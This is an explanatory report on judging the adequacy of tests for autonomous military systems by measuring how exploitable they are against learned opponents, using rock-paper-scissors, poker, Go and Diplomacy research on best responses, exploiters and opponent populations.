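# Diversity and Exploitability of Learned Opponents as a Measure of Test Adequacy

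## Why can a system beat every opponent in its test and still be easy to beat?

Armed forces use computer simulations to find out how an autonomous system, such as an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own manoeuvres, would fare in combat. Programmers used to write the simulated enemy by hand as a list of rules, but developers now increasingly train it by machine learning, which makes it a learned opponent. A good score against such opponents is evidence only of how the system does against those particular opponents. People who build game-playing AI ran into this problem early, because some of their strongest programs had weaknesses that ordinary play did not reveal. They call the size of such a weakness exploitability, and they have developed ways to estimate it and to assemble opponents that expose it.

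### The simulation and the policies in it

Defence organisations sort simulations by which parts are real. In a live simulation, such as a field exercise, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual simulation, such as a flight simulator, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems; according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition, real people can make inputs but have no part in determining the outcome. AMSO, the US Army's modelling office, called this division problematic in its *Modeling & Simulation Glossary*, partly because it has no place for simulated people working real equipment, such as smart vehicles. Autonomous systems are close to this missing category. The software that would fly the real aircraft can often fly the simulated one too, so the simulation need not imitate a pilot on the system's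 own side, but it still has to supply an enemy. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) lets testers simulate threats when they cannot get the real ones, and scenarios that are too large or too dangerous to stage live.

Each side in such a simulation follows a policy, a rule that determines an agent's actions from what it observes. A policy can be a page of if-then statements or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. It can also include chance, so that the same radar picture leads to a left turn 70% of the time and a right turn 30% of the time.

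Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The developer picks a starting policy, often one that acts at random, and a reward, such as +1 for shooting down the other aircraft and −1 for losing one's own. The policy flies many engagements, and after each batch the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely.

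When an agent plays against an opponent, its reward depends on both policies. The choice of opponents therefore shapes what the agent learns, as Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles*. They trained two populations of 15 agents on a small game with three winning strategies, changing only the choice of opponents. In one population every agent trained against all the others, and in the other each agent trained only against itself. The two populations took radically different paths through the space of strategies.

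Self-play is the easiest way to supply opponents because it needs no human players or scripts. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a loop in which the developer trains a new version that does better against the current agent, replaces the agent with that version, and repeats. The opponent also stays at about the right level, which matters because an agent learns almost nothing from an opponent it beats whatever it does. Self-play has worked well in chess and Go, and any version the developer saves during training could serve as a test opponent.

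A scripted opponent is still useful to testers because it follows the same rules in every run, and an analyst can trace each of its actions to a line of doctrine. But it contains only the tactics its author thought of, and a system that has trained against it can win by learning its habits. A learned opponent may find tactics that nobody wrote down, and testers can retrain it each time the system changes. Balduzzi and colleagues argue more generally that beating known agents is not enough, and that somebody has to generate opponents whose behaviour is unknown. Real enemies will also use AI. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires tests to include the full range of relevant threats expected during a program's life, including AI-based threats.

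### A system that beats rock and paper

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The system under test chooses its moves at random, playing paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

The system plays paper two times in three and scissors one time in three. Against an opponent that always plays rock, its paper wins and its scissors lose, so it gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per round on average. Against an opponent that always plays paper, its paper ties and its scissors win, so it again gains 1/3. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, its paper loses and its scissors tie, so it loses 2/3 per round on average. The table compares these results with those of a player who picks each move one time in three.

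| System under test | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that the test population consists of the rock player and the paper player. The tester will report that the system is robust, because it beats both opponents by the same margin. Testing it against a mix of the two won't reveal a weakness, since a player who switches between rock and paper in any proportion also loses 1/3 per round. The tester will even rank this system above the one in the second row, which only ties but which nobody can beat on average. Yet anyone can beat the higher-ranked system by playing scissors every time.

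A system's best response is the policy that does best against it, which for the first system is scissors. The game value is the result each side can expect when both play optimally. Here it is 0, and the optimal play is the even mixture in the second row. Exploitability is how far a system's expected result against its best response falls below the game value. It is 2/3 for the first system and 0 for the even mixture.

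The test can miss the system's weakness because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Here, the system beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats the system. A test with only rock and paper doesn't reveal this cycle, because its results form a consistent ranking in which the system beats paper, paper beats rock, and the system beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues also use rock and paper to warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the observer has seen only part of. Without further assumptions about the game, nobody can draw strong conclusions about the whole game from a finite population.

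Self-play can go in circles. If the first agent plays rock, the version trained to beat it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds of training the developer has the original strategy again.

In chess, the Elo system gives each player a single rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. Garnelo and colleagues show that if such a model held exactly, a small improvement against one opponent would never hurt an agent against another, and the choice of opponents would matter little. A tester could then use just a few opponents near the system's level. Real games depart from this model to varying degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the type they study (two players, zero-sum, both sides drawing on the same set of agents) is the sum of a transitive part and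 a cyclic part, and they add that few games are purely one or the other. They say cycles often arise where players move at the same time or have incomplete information, as in poker and the strategy game StarCraft. Combat has both features. It also departs from their assumptions because the two sides rarely have the same equipment, but that gives a tester no reason to expect fewer cycles.

### Why a thousand more opponents may not help

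Increasing the population from two opponents to a thousand adds almost nothing to the test if each new training run ends near rock or near paper. Against an opponent that plays scissors in a fraction s of rounds and divides the rest between rock and paper in any way, the system's average gain is 1/3 − s. An opponent that mostly plays rock but plays scissors one round in a hundred therefore lowers the gain only from 0.333 to 0.323. The test won't show the system losing unless it includes an opponent that plays scissors more than a third of the time. A thousand near-copies will give similar results, which will look like strong evidence that the system is hard to beat.

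A larger test reduces statistical error. After a thousand rounds against the rock player, the estimate of the system's gain has a standard error of about 0.03, but it applies only to rock players.

Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent redundant if it behaves identically to some mixture of the other agents in its population. Adding redundant agents doesn't change the population's gamescape, which is roughly the set of all payoff patterns that mixtures of its members can produce. In their example, adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors gives the table of results a fourth row, but the gamescape remains the same triangle. Near-copies enlarge it only slightly.

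An opponent in the game would soon discover that scissors works. A player who chose moves at random with equal odds would go ten rounds without rock less than 2 percent of the time. Once an opponent suspects that rock never comes, scissors is safe to try, since it wins or ties every round. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, that military systems face a similar risk. Autonomous systems make decisions systematically, whether from hard-coded rules or learned policies, and a system that reliably beat the humans in its test could still be brittle.

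Porter and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. By their account, it did well early in its first game against professionals, but the human players identified its policy and found a counter-strategy before the game ended. A retrained version beat the world champions 2–0 the next year. When OpenAI opened that version to the public for a few days, some players worked out its policy and began to win consistently. Porter and colleagues rely on press reports and give no win rates, so the example shows that a strong system can be exploitable in a complex game, but not how large the weakness was. A weakness that takes years to find matters less than one that takes an afternoon, and they recommend that testers measure how much exposure to the system, time or resources an adversary needs to discover its policy and counter it.

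### Realism, strength and coverage

Realism, strength and coverage are separate properties of an opponent population. Its members are realistic if an actual enemy could have their equipment and might behave as they do. They are strong if they win often against a broad field. The population has coverage if, for any system that might be tested, it contains a member that exploits that system about as well as any admissible opponent could. An admissible opponent respects the physical, informational and rule-based limits declared for the test. An enemy aircraft that turns more tightly than its airframe allows might beat the system easily, but the tester would learn nothing from that result.

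Garnelo and colleagues describe the ideal that coverage aims for. On one definition, an agent's absolute performance is its worst result against any possible agent. Nobody can test against every possible agent, so a finite set of evaluators has to stand in for them. The set does this well when it contains a near-best response to whichever agent is being evaluated.

A population of test opponents can be realistic and strong but still have poor coverage, meaning that it omits opponents that would beat the system. For example, a population might contain only rock and paper. Both might faithfully copy what some enemy has done, and both are as strong as scissors, since each of the three wins once and loses once in a round robin. Checking realism and strength would therefore not reveal that scissors is missing. In larger games, the opponent that beats the system may even be weak in general. Programs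 that play Go better than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat. From here on, this report focuses on coverage, with realism as a constraint.

The US military already has a procedure for checking realism, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines its steps. Verification determines whether a model or simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. For the rock player, it would confirm that the player plays rock. Validation determines how accurately the model or simulation represents the real world for a specific intended use, so here it would confirm that some real enemy plays rock. Accreditation officially certifies that the model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Where a simulation represents foreign forces, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes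 the final decision on validation.

A test is adequate when it provides enough evidence for the conclusions that people will draw from it. The Department of Defense requires its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to evaluate test adequacy when reporting on the systems that office oversees. The rock-and-paper test is adequate for the claim that the system beats players of rock and paper, but not for the claim that it is hard to beat. Accrediting both opponents would not change that, because adequacy is a property of the test as a whole.

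### Opponents for training and opponents for testing

Developers also use opponent populations to train systems, and training requires different opponents from testing. Garnelo and colleagues distinguish the learner, the trainers it practises against and the evaluators that measure it, and they observe that in practice the trainers often serve as evaluators too. A good trainer has to be beatable some of the time, because an agent learns little from an opponent that always crushes it, but an evaluator can win every game, provided that it is admissible.

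The worked example shows what happens when a developer trains and tests a system against the same population. Suppose the developer trains against the rock player and the paper player, looking for the policy with the best guaranteed result against either one. The training produces the system in the example, which plays paper two times in three and scissors one time in three, with a guarantee of 1/3 per round. Playing rock in any fraction r of rounds lowers the best possible guarantee to 1/3 − r, so the system also learns never to play rock, the only move that beats scissors. Testing it against the same two players confirms only that the training worked.

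The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing forbids testers to validate a model on data used to create, fit or train it. That rule concerns how well a simulation matches live data, not opponent populations, but the same reasoning suggests that the opponents in a test should be ones the developer never trained against. Using separate opponents does not ensure that they cover the range of possible strategies, though. A tester who trained new rock and paper players without seeing the developer's would measure the same gain of 1/3.

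## How is exploitability measured, and what does a search that finds nothing show?

A tester who can't be sure that a set of opponents covers the range of possible strategies can instead search for the opponent against which the system scores worst. For the rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section, this takes three trials, one for each move. In a larger game, the tester has to train an exploiter. If the training fails, the system may be hard to beat or the exploiter may not have been good enough, and the tester can't tell which from the score.

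### Best response, game value and NashConv

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average result when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows policy π₂. Player 2's average result is then u₂(π₁, π₂) = −u₁(π₁, π₂). Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, a paper mostly from the AI company DeepMind, build their measure from four quantities:

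- The best response to π₁, written b(π₁), is the policy for player 2 that makes u₁(π₁, π₂) as low as possible.
- The game value for player 1 is v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂), which is the best average result that player 1 can guarantee. Player 2's game value is v₂ = −v₁.
- The shortfall of π₁ is δ₁ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b(π₁)). Player 2's shortfall, δ₂, has the same form.
- NashConv is the sum of the two shortfalls, δ₁ + δ₂.

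The exploitability of a single system is its shortfall. Timbers and colleagues use the word for an average, NashConv divided by the number of players, so a reader has to check whether a published figure covers one player or both. The rock-paper-scissors player has a shortfall of 2/3. If it played both sides, its NashConv would be 4/3 and the average would again be 2/3. When NashConv is 0, neither player can gain by switching policies, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

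Researchers like NashConv partly because they can compute it without knowing the game value, which is in general as hard to find as an optimal policy. Since v₁ + v₂ = 0, the game values cancel, and NashConv is the sum of what a best response wins against each player's policy.

A military tester usually can't use this shortcut. The test concerns one side, such as a group of interceptors defending a base, and the two sides have different equipment, so the game value isn't 0, and nobody knows it. The tester can still measure the system's result against the most damaging opponent found. If the interceptors stop 40 percent of that opponent's raids, they can't guarantee stopping more than 40 percent. The tester would need the game value to know whether a better policy could guarantee more with the same interceptors.

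### Exact answers in small games

A computer can find the exact best response to a frozen policy if it can visit every situation that the game allows. In *NashDreamer*, which introduces a method for training game-playing agents, Holeček and Lisý (2026) do this in two stages. They first query the trained network in every situation where it might have to move, to build a complete table of its policy. Their program then works backwards from the ends of the game, so that when it reaches a decision it already has the values of all the later ones. At each of the responder's decisions, it computes the average result of every available action and keeps the best one.

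Hidden information complicates the second stage. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so they must choose one action for all the hands the opponent might hold. Game theorists call a group of situations that a player can't tell apart an information set. The program weights each possible hand by how likely the deal was and by how likely the frozen policy, holding that hand, was to make the bets it made.

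Leduc poker, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting, has 936 information sets. Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response there takes 30 microseconds if the policy is already in table form. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) computed exact exploitability in three much larger games, each with between 23 million and 52 million information sets. Two of these games have more than 27 billion states.

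The computation grows in proportion to the number of states, however, and the games people play are far larger. According to Timbers and colleagues, exact calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Fan and Farina therefore evaluated their no-limit hold'em agent only by playing matches. Over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 0.033 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with an uncertainty of 0.019. This result is evidence that the agent plays at least about as well as Slumbot, but it does not measure how much a best response would win against the agent.

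Combat simulations are large games. A simulated aircraft that chooses among ten manoeuvres once a second for one minute has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of manoeuvres, not counting the opponent's choices, the starting positions or the weapons. Nobody can enumerate that many, so a tester has to search for a good response and accept that it may not be the best one.

### Searching for a best response

Poker researchers were the first of these groups to need a substitute, and Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling proposed local best response (LBR). As Timbers and colleagues describe it, LBR keeps a running estimate of the frozen player's cards, based on that player's known policy. At each turn it searches only a short way ahead. It values each possible action with a simple poker rule that assumes the opponent will call every bet from then on, and takes the action with the highest value.

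LBR takes little compute, and it has exploited a surprising number of past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. But it works only in poker, and its results depend on which bets the researcher lets it make. Timbers and colleagues report that it sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make two sizes of raise. A true best response could never do worse with more options, since it could ignore the extra ones, so LBR must have overvalued some of the raises.

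The replacement that Timbers and colleagues propose, approximate best response (ABR), starts from the observation that freezing one player turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. The frozen system doesn't adapt, so the exploiter can treat its moves as part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards. Ordinary reinforcement learning then applies, and the optimal policy in this new environment is by definition the best response. ABR adds a search before each of the exploiter's moves:

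1. The program draws a possible hidden state, such as the opponent's cards, using the exact probabilities that follow from the frozen policy and from what the exploiter has seen.
2. It plays forward from that state in simulation. A neural network suggests the exploiter's moves, and the frozen policy supplies the system's. If the simulation stops before the game ends, the network estimates the result.
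3. It records the result and repeats the first two steps, returning more often to moves that have done well. In the card and dice games it ran 800 simulations.
4. It chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

As games finish, the training program adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the games' results, so that later searches begin with better suggestions. The search uses only cards the opponent might hold, never its actual cards. An exploiter with access to the actual cards would win more than any legitimate opponent could, so the tester would overestimate the system's exploitability.

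No exploiter can win more on average than the best response. An exploiter's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the best response's, apart from sampling error, even if the exploiter was trained badly.

### Tests against known answers

Timbers and colleagues first tested ABR in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Leduc poker, which has fewer than a thousand information sets, a player that moves at random has a NashConv of 4.74. ABR found 4.72 when it stored its values in a table, but only 4.07 when it used a neural network, as it would have to in a large game. The network version underestimated NashConv by 14 percent, even in a small game against a random player.

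They also trained an agent in Leduc poker with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it with a nearly optimal player. The agent lost 0.72 a game. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the random player's. NashConv covers both seats, so the 0.72 should be compared with half of it, about 2.39 a game. The nearly optimal player therefore won only about 30 percent of what a best response would have won. ABR found 4.46 of the 4.78.

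The nearly optimal player gained so much less than it could have because it plays to be unbeatable and doesn't try to exploit mistakes. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, since it ties on average against every opponent. A tester who uses the strongest available opponent may therefore learn little about how badly the system could lose.

For a larger check, Timbers and colleagues used two-player hold'em with simple players whose NashConv they could work out by hand. They describe the game in the text as no-limit hold'em with four permitted actions and 4.42 × 10¹³ information sets, but in the caption of their results as limit hold'em. The figures are in big blinds per game.

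| Frozen player | True NashConv | Found by LBR | Found by ABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Both methods fully exploited the player that always folds, since this only requires betting. Against the player that always calls, LBR found almost all of the exploitability because its built-in assumption about the opponent was exactly right, while ABR missed 31 percent. LBR missed 35 percent against the random player, where winning the most requires planning several moves ahead, which LBR doesn't do. Neither method's result showed that it had missed anything. Since both figures are lower bounds, a tester can run both methods and report the higher one, which in all three cases is within about 1 percent of the true value.

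### The attack on an AlphaZero replica

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play and runs a search before each move. Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions from scratch and used ABR to attack frozen copies. Even without search, the Go version won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. ABR still learned a highly effective way to beat it, however much search the Go version ran before each move.

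The exploit depended on how computers score Go. Human players remove "dead" stones, which can't avoid capture, before they count the result, but most computer versions of the game leave them on the board. The exploiter didn't pass until the board was nearly full. The game ended when both players passed, and the exploiter won the count. The AlphaZero replica predicted until the end that it would win. Its network evaluated a lost position as a certain win, and gave passing such a low probability that the search considered it only at the very end. In one position, enough search lowered the estimated value of passing to 0.23 (where 1 is a certain win), but by then the replica had used so many of its simulations on that move that it passed anyway.

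Human players would have scored these games as wins for the replica. Whether the exploit is admissible therefore depends on the rules the tester declares, and the same question applies to the later attacks on KataGo, a stronger Go program. A military simulator has scoring rules too, such as when an aircraft counts as destroyed, and an exploiter may learn to exploit the rule without learning any tactics. The tester would then have found a fault in the simulator, which is useful but isn't evidence about the system.

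The chess version gave the opposite result. ABR beat a copy that had trained on 50,000 batches of games, but it couldn't beat copies trained on 100,000 or more. This failure did not mean the later copies were robust. The full agent beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at difficulty level 5 but at no higher level. Timbers and colleagues think ABR never won a game against the later copies, so it had no successes to learn from. ABR struggled in chess generally, and drew about 10 percent of its games even against a player that moved at random. The researchers did no tuning for these attacks because each one needed 68 specialised AI processors running for a day.

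### When one losing line counts as much as resigning

Exploitability has a further drawback in games like chess, where the result is a win, a draw or a loss and nothing is hidden or random. Suppose a grandmaster-level program always plays the same move in the same position, and one sequence of moves beats it. The best response plays that sequence and wins every time. The program's exploitability is then the maximum possible, the same as that of a program that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues make this point and suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by how much training the exploiter needs.

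In their own Go results, ABR found an exploit at every setting, so all the settings would look equally bad in a table of final win rates. But ABR took significantly longer to find one when the replica searched more before each move. A tester would want to know that the extra search made the replica harder to exploit. The time taken to find an exploit is also close to the measure that Porter and colleagues recommended for military systems.

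Combat is less all-or-nothing than chess. Missiles miss and sensors fail, so even a best response won't always win, and a force can lose one aircraft or ten. Exploitability can therefore still separate a good system from a bad one. But it doesn't measure how much effort the enemy needs to exploit the system, so a tester should report that too.

The amount of computing needed to find an exploit depends on the exploiter's algorithm, how well its developers tuned it and what it knew at the start, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. A better method can find the same exploit with much less computing. Two systems can be compared if they face the same exploiter with the same settings, but a figure such as "two weeks of computing" can't be interpreted without a description of the exploiter and how it searched. The most informative report is a curve of the exploiter's results over the course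 of its training, because a single final score doesn't show whether the exploiter succeeded on the first day or the last.

### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

The definitions so far assume a zero-sum game, but wars are rarely zero-sum. Both sides prefer to keep their own aircraft, and both may want to avoid hitting civilians. If a developer rewards an exploiter only for making the system do badly, the exploiter gets no reward for protecting its own side.

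*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, meaning behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentives in the underlying game. The problem is most obvious in cooperative games. In one of the paper's examples, two players share a reward, and the second player has an action that gives both −1 whatever the first does. An adversary minimising the first player's reward will always take that action. The first player learns nothing from this, because no policy could have prevented the loss.

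They fix this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the other player could have. This rules out the action that always gives −1, because another action is always better. In the example, the first player can then guarantee itself an average of at least 0.5 by mixing its two good actions evenly. The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the system most is already a best response to the system's policy.

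Lauffer and colleagues produce such adversaries by training two agents together. The adversary learns only to get as much reward as it can with a training partner, the manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave so that the adversary, in adapting to it, picks up habits that will make the system do badly. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the system.

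In the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy and 4.6 when paired with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to expect the cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. Moving counterclockwise is also reasonable, so the low score reveals a real weakness in the agent.

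A second experiment, a coin-collecting game in which the players couldn't see each other, shows how much the adversary's objective matters. The ordinary adversary, which wasn't required to be rational, reduced every system it faced to zero by refusing to collect coins. A self-play agent that had earned 0.98 in training still earned 0.96 against a rational adversary. Another rational adversary, whose goal was to find partners with whom this agent did badly but a second agent did well, brought it down to 0.16, exposing a large weakness that the first rational adversary had almost entirely missed.

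For a military test, the requirement would rule out an enemy that sacrifices its whole force to destroy one drone, unless that trade serves the enemy's aims. The tester has to write those aims down as a reward and may get them wrong. An enemy who cares less about losses than the tester assumed could use tactics that the test excluded as irrational.

### When the exploiter finds nothing

The attacks above failed for different reasons. The chess exploiter never got a first win to learn from, LBR didn't look far enough ahead, and the first rational adversary was pursuing the wrong goal. A tester who had only one of these results could have concluded from the system's good score that it was robust. Some checks can catch a weak exploiter, but none can prove that an exploiter was strong enough.

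Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used one such check on Solly, an agent that plays a simplified version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They trained exploiters for a million steps each against frozen versions of it. In the three-player game, an exploiter facing two copies of an early version won about 1 unit per round, compared with about 0.25 against later versions. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. To test whether their exploiters were too small, they trained one with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better. This is good evidence that network size wasn't the obstacle, but the larger network used the same learning algorithm and could have missed the same weaknesses. They describe their figures as a lower bound on exploitability.

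Holeček and Lisý compared agents in two games too large for exact calculation, a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. They froze each agent and, for each seat, trained ten exploiters that differed only in their random seed. Each exploiter got 3,000 training steps and then played 100,000 games. They took the highest result for each seat and added the two. They state that the totals are lower bounds on NashConv and should not be compared with results from any other budget.

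For the least exploitable Battleship agent, taking the highest of the ten seeds gave a lower bound of 0.817, while their average was 0.612. A tester who trained only one exploiter per seat would therefore typically have underestimated even this lower bound by a quarter. Taking the maximum does carry a small risk of overestimation, because the winning exploiter may have been lucky in its evaluation games. The effect is negligible with 100,000 games, but it might not be with fifty runs of a slow combat simulator, and the tester should then test the chosen exploiter again on new runs.

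The last safeguard is to flag searches that have certainly failed. An opponent could always play the frozen policy itself, so a best response must do at least as well against that policy as the policy does against itself. Holeček and Lisý flag any result where the exploiter falls short of this. None of their main results needed the flag, but when they averaged the seeds instead, the figure for the least exploitable Goofspiel agent did, because the exploiters fell short in two of ten training runs. Without the flag, an unusually low figure there would have made the agent look unusually robust.

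An exploiter can pass this test and still be far from the best response, since it only has to match a policy that wasn't designed to exploit anything. The test also requires the system to be able to play the enemy's side, and a policy that flies an interceptor usually can't fly the bomber it is chasing. In that case, a tester could compare the exploiter with the best opponent already in the test population, and distrust it if it does worse against the system than that opponent does.

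These budgeted searches did reveal differences that did not show up in matches between agents. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý saw no difference in win rate when their new agents played the older ones, but exploiters won about half as much from the best new agent (0.168) as from the best older one (0.356).

### How much ten failures prove

Statistics can put a limit on what a series of failed searches shows. Before starting, the tester has to define success, for example an exploiter that wins more than half of its engagements. Let p be the probability that one search succeeds. If the searches are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten searches and p = 0.26, this is about 0.05. Ten failures are therefore quite possible if 20 percent of such searches would succeed, but they would be surprising if 30 percent would. In the usual terms, the 95 percent upper bound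 on the success rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Searches, all failed | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failed search, which may be all a busy test programme runs, rules out almost nothing. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of searches, not the number of games. Holeček and Lisý played 100,000 games with each exploiter, which measures precisely how good that exploiter is, but each exploiter still counts as one attempt at finding a weakness.

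Even the 5 percent bound is weaker than it sounds. If an enemy ran 14 independent searches, each with a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would more likely than not succeed. The bound also doesn't measure how severe a weakness is. A search that would succeed one time in a hundred might find a tactic that defeats the system in every engagement.

A more basic limitation is that p describes only searches like the ones the tester ran, with the same algorithm, budget, reward and starting point. For example, a programming error might leave a rock-paper-scissors exploiter able to play only rock and paper. If it failed 59 times out of 59 against the system from the previous section, the tester could correctly conclude that such searches succeed less than 5 percent of the time, but an exploiter that can play scissors would still succeed at once. Different random seeds don't help, because every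 run has the same error. Timbers and colleagues ran their chess attack three times and got similar results. If the exploiter failed because it could never win a first game, further runs would have failed for the same reason.

The attack's budget matters for the same reason. In Go, ABR took longer to find its exploit when the replica searched more. If the researchers had stopped every attack early, the attacks on the versions that searched most would have looked like failures, and repeating them at the same length would not have changed that.

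A tester can make the bound cover more kinds of search by drawing each search's algorithm, reward and starting policy at random from a list, so that p becomes the success rate for the whole list. Fifty-nine failures would then support a broader claim, but a method drawn one time in twenty would have been tried only about three times. The bound would still not cover methods missing from the list.

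### Levels of access

The exploiter's access to the system also affects the result. Researchers describe levels of access with terms borrowed from security testing, though they don't all define them the same way. With black-box access, an exploiter can only play against the system and observe what an ordinary opponent would, including who won. With gray-box access, it can also query the system for the action it would take in situations the exploiter chooses, and perhaps for the probability of that action, but it can't see the system's internal parameters. White-box access includes the parameters.

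Dewey and colleagues' exploiters learned by playing, so black-box access would be enough for them, provided that the system stays frozen for a million steps. ABR needs gray-box access because it uses the frozen policy to search and to infer the hidden cards. In the chess and Go attacks, ABR had only a partial view of the replica it played. Its search used the raw suggestions of the replica's network, but the replica also ran its own search.

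*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) found that access can change the conclusion. It studied Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, without negotiation, and measured how well one exploiter did against six copies of an agent. On each turn, the exploiter sampled candidate moves for itself and likely moves for its opponents, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and made the move with the best average.

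The strongest exploiter drew half of its candidate moves from the frozen agent's own policy and judged positions with the agent's value estimates. It won up to 48 percent of games, compared with about 14 percent expected for a seventh copy of the agent, and further training of the agents hardly changed this. A second exploiter took its candidate moves from a model that imitated human players and its value estimates from a separate training run, and it saw only a few samples of the agent's likely moves. It became less successful as the agents trained, so how much the agents' robustness appeared to improve depended on which exploiter was used.

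Both measures are useful to a military tester. An exploiter with limited access is closer to an enemy who meets the system in combat a few times. One with full access searches more efficiently, so its failure is stronger evidence that there is little to find, but its success may depend on knowledge that an enemy won't have. Enemies may not always be limited to black-box access, since one that recovers a crashed aircraft with its software intact could query the system for as long as it likes.

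## How are populations of learned opponents built?

Training a new exploiter for every system takes a lot of compute, and each run produces only one opponent. Developers have therefore also looked for ways to build a population of opponents that they can reuse. Their methods differ mainly in which opponents each new member trains against.

### Self-play and fictitious play

Plain self-play trains each new version only against the latest one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors breaks that assumption because its strategies beat one another in a cycle. Cycles are harder to notice in a larger game, but a developer can look for them by saving old versions and playing the current one against all of them.

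*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers trained one variant by self-play alone. Averaged over training, it won only 46 percent of games against whichever of its past versions was hardest for it to beat. Yet its Elo rating against a separate set of test opponents was 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the best training scheme in the comparison. A tester could not have learned from the rating alone that the program had forgotten how to beat some of its past versions.

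Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is an older remedy. In each round, both players choose the best response to the average of the other's past play. Robinson proved that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*).

Convergence can be slow. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors and break ties between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors. They then play paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. After 100 rounds, each has played rock 40 times, paper 27 times and scissors 33 times. An opponent who always played paper would win 0.07 per round against that mix of moves. When ties are broken at random, Cloud and colleagues show that halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds. In their variant, each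 player prepares for the opponent's next best response, and halving the exploitability in this game takes only about twice as many rounds.

Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to games too large to represent as a table. The developer saves versions of the agent during training and uses reinforcement learning to find a good response to an even mixture of all of them. In the AlphaStar experiments, this largely stopped the forgetting, and the lowest win rate against past versions rose from 46 to 69 percent. But the rating fell from 1,519 to 1,143. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats if it plays all its past versions equally often.

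### PSRO by hand

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) also trains each new member against a mixture of existing ones, but it calculates the mixture from their results against each other. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a generalisation of an algorithm called double oracle. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method, describe a loop with four steps:

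1. Play the members of the population against each other in the simulator and enter their average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, in which each player's only choice is which member to send, and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution is a mixture of members.
3. Freeze that mixture and train an approximate best response to it.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat, until a set number of rounds has passed or the best response gains less than some threshold.

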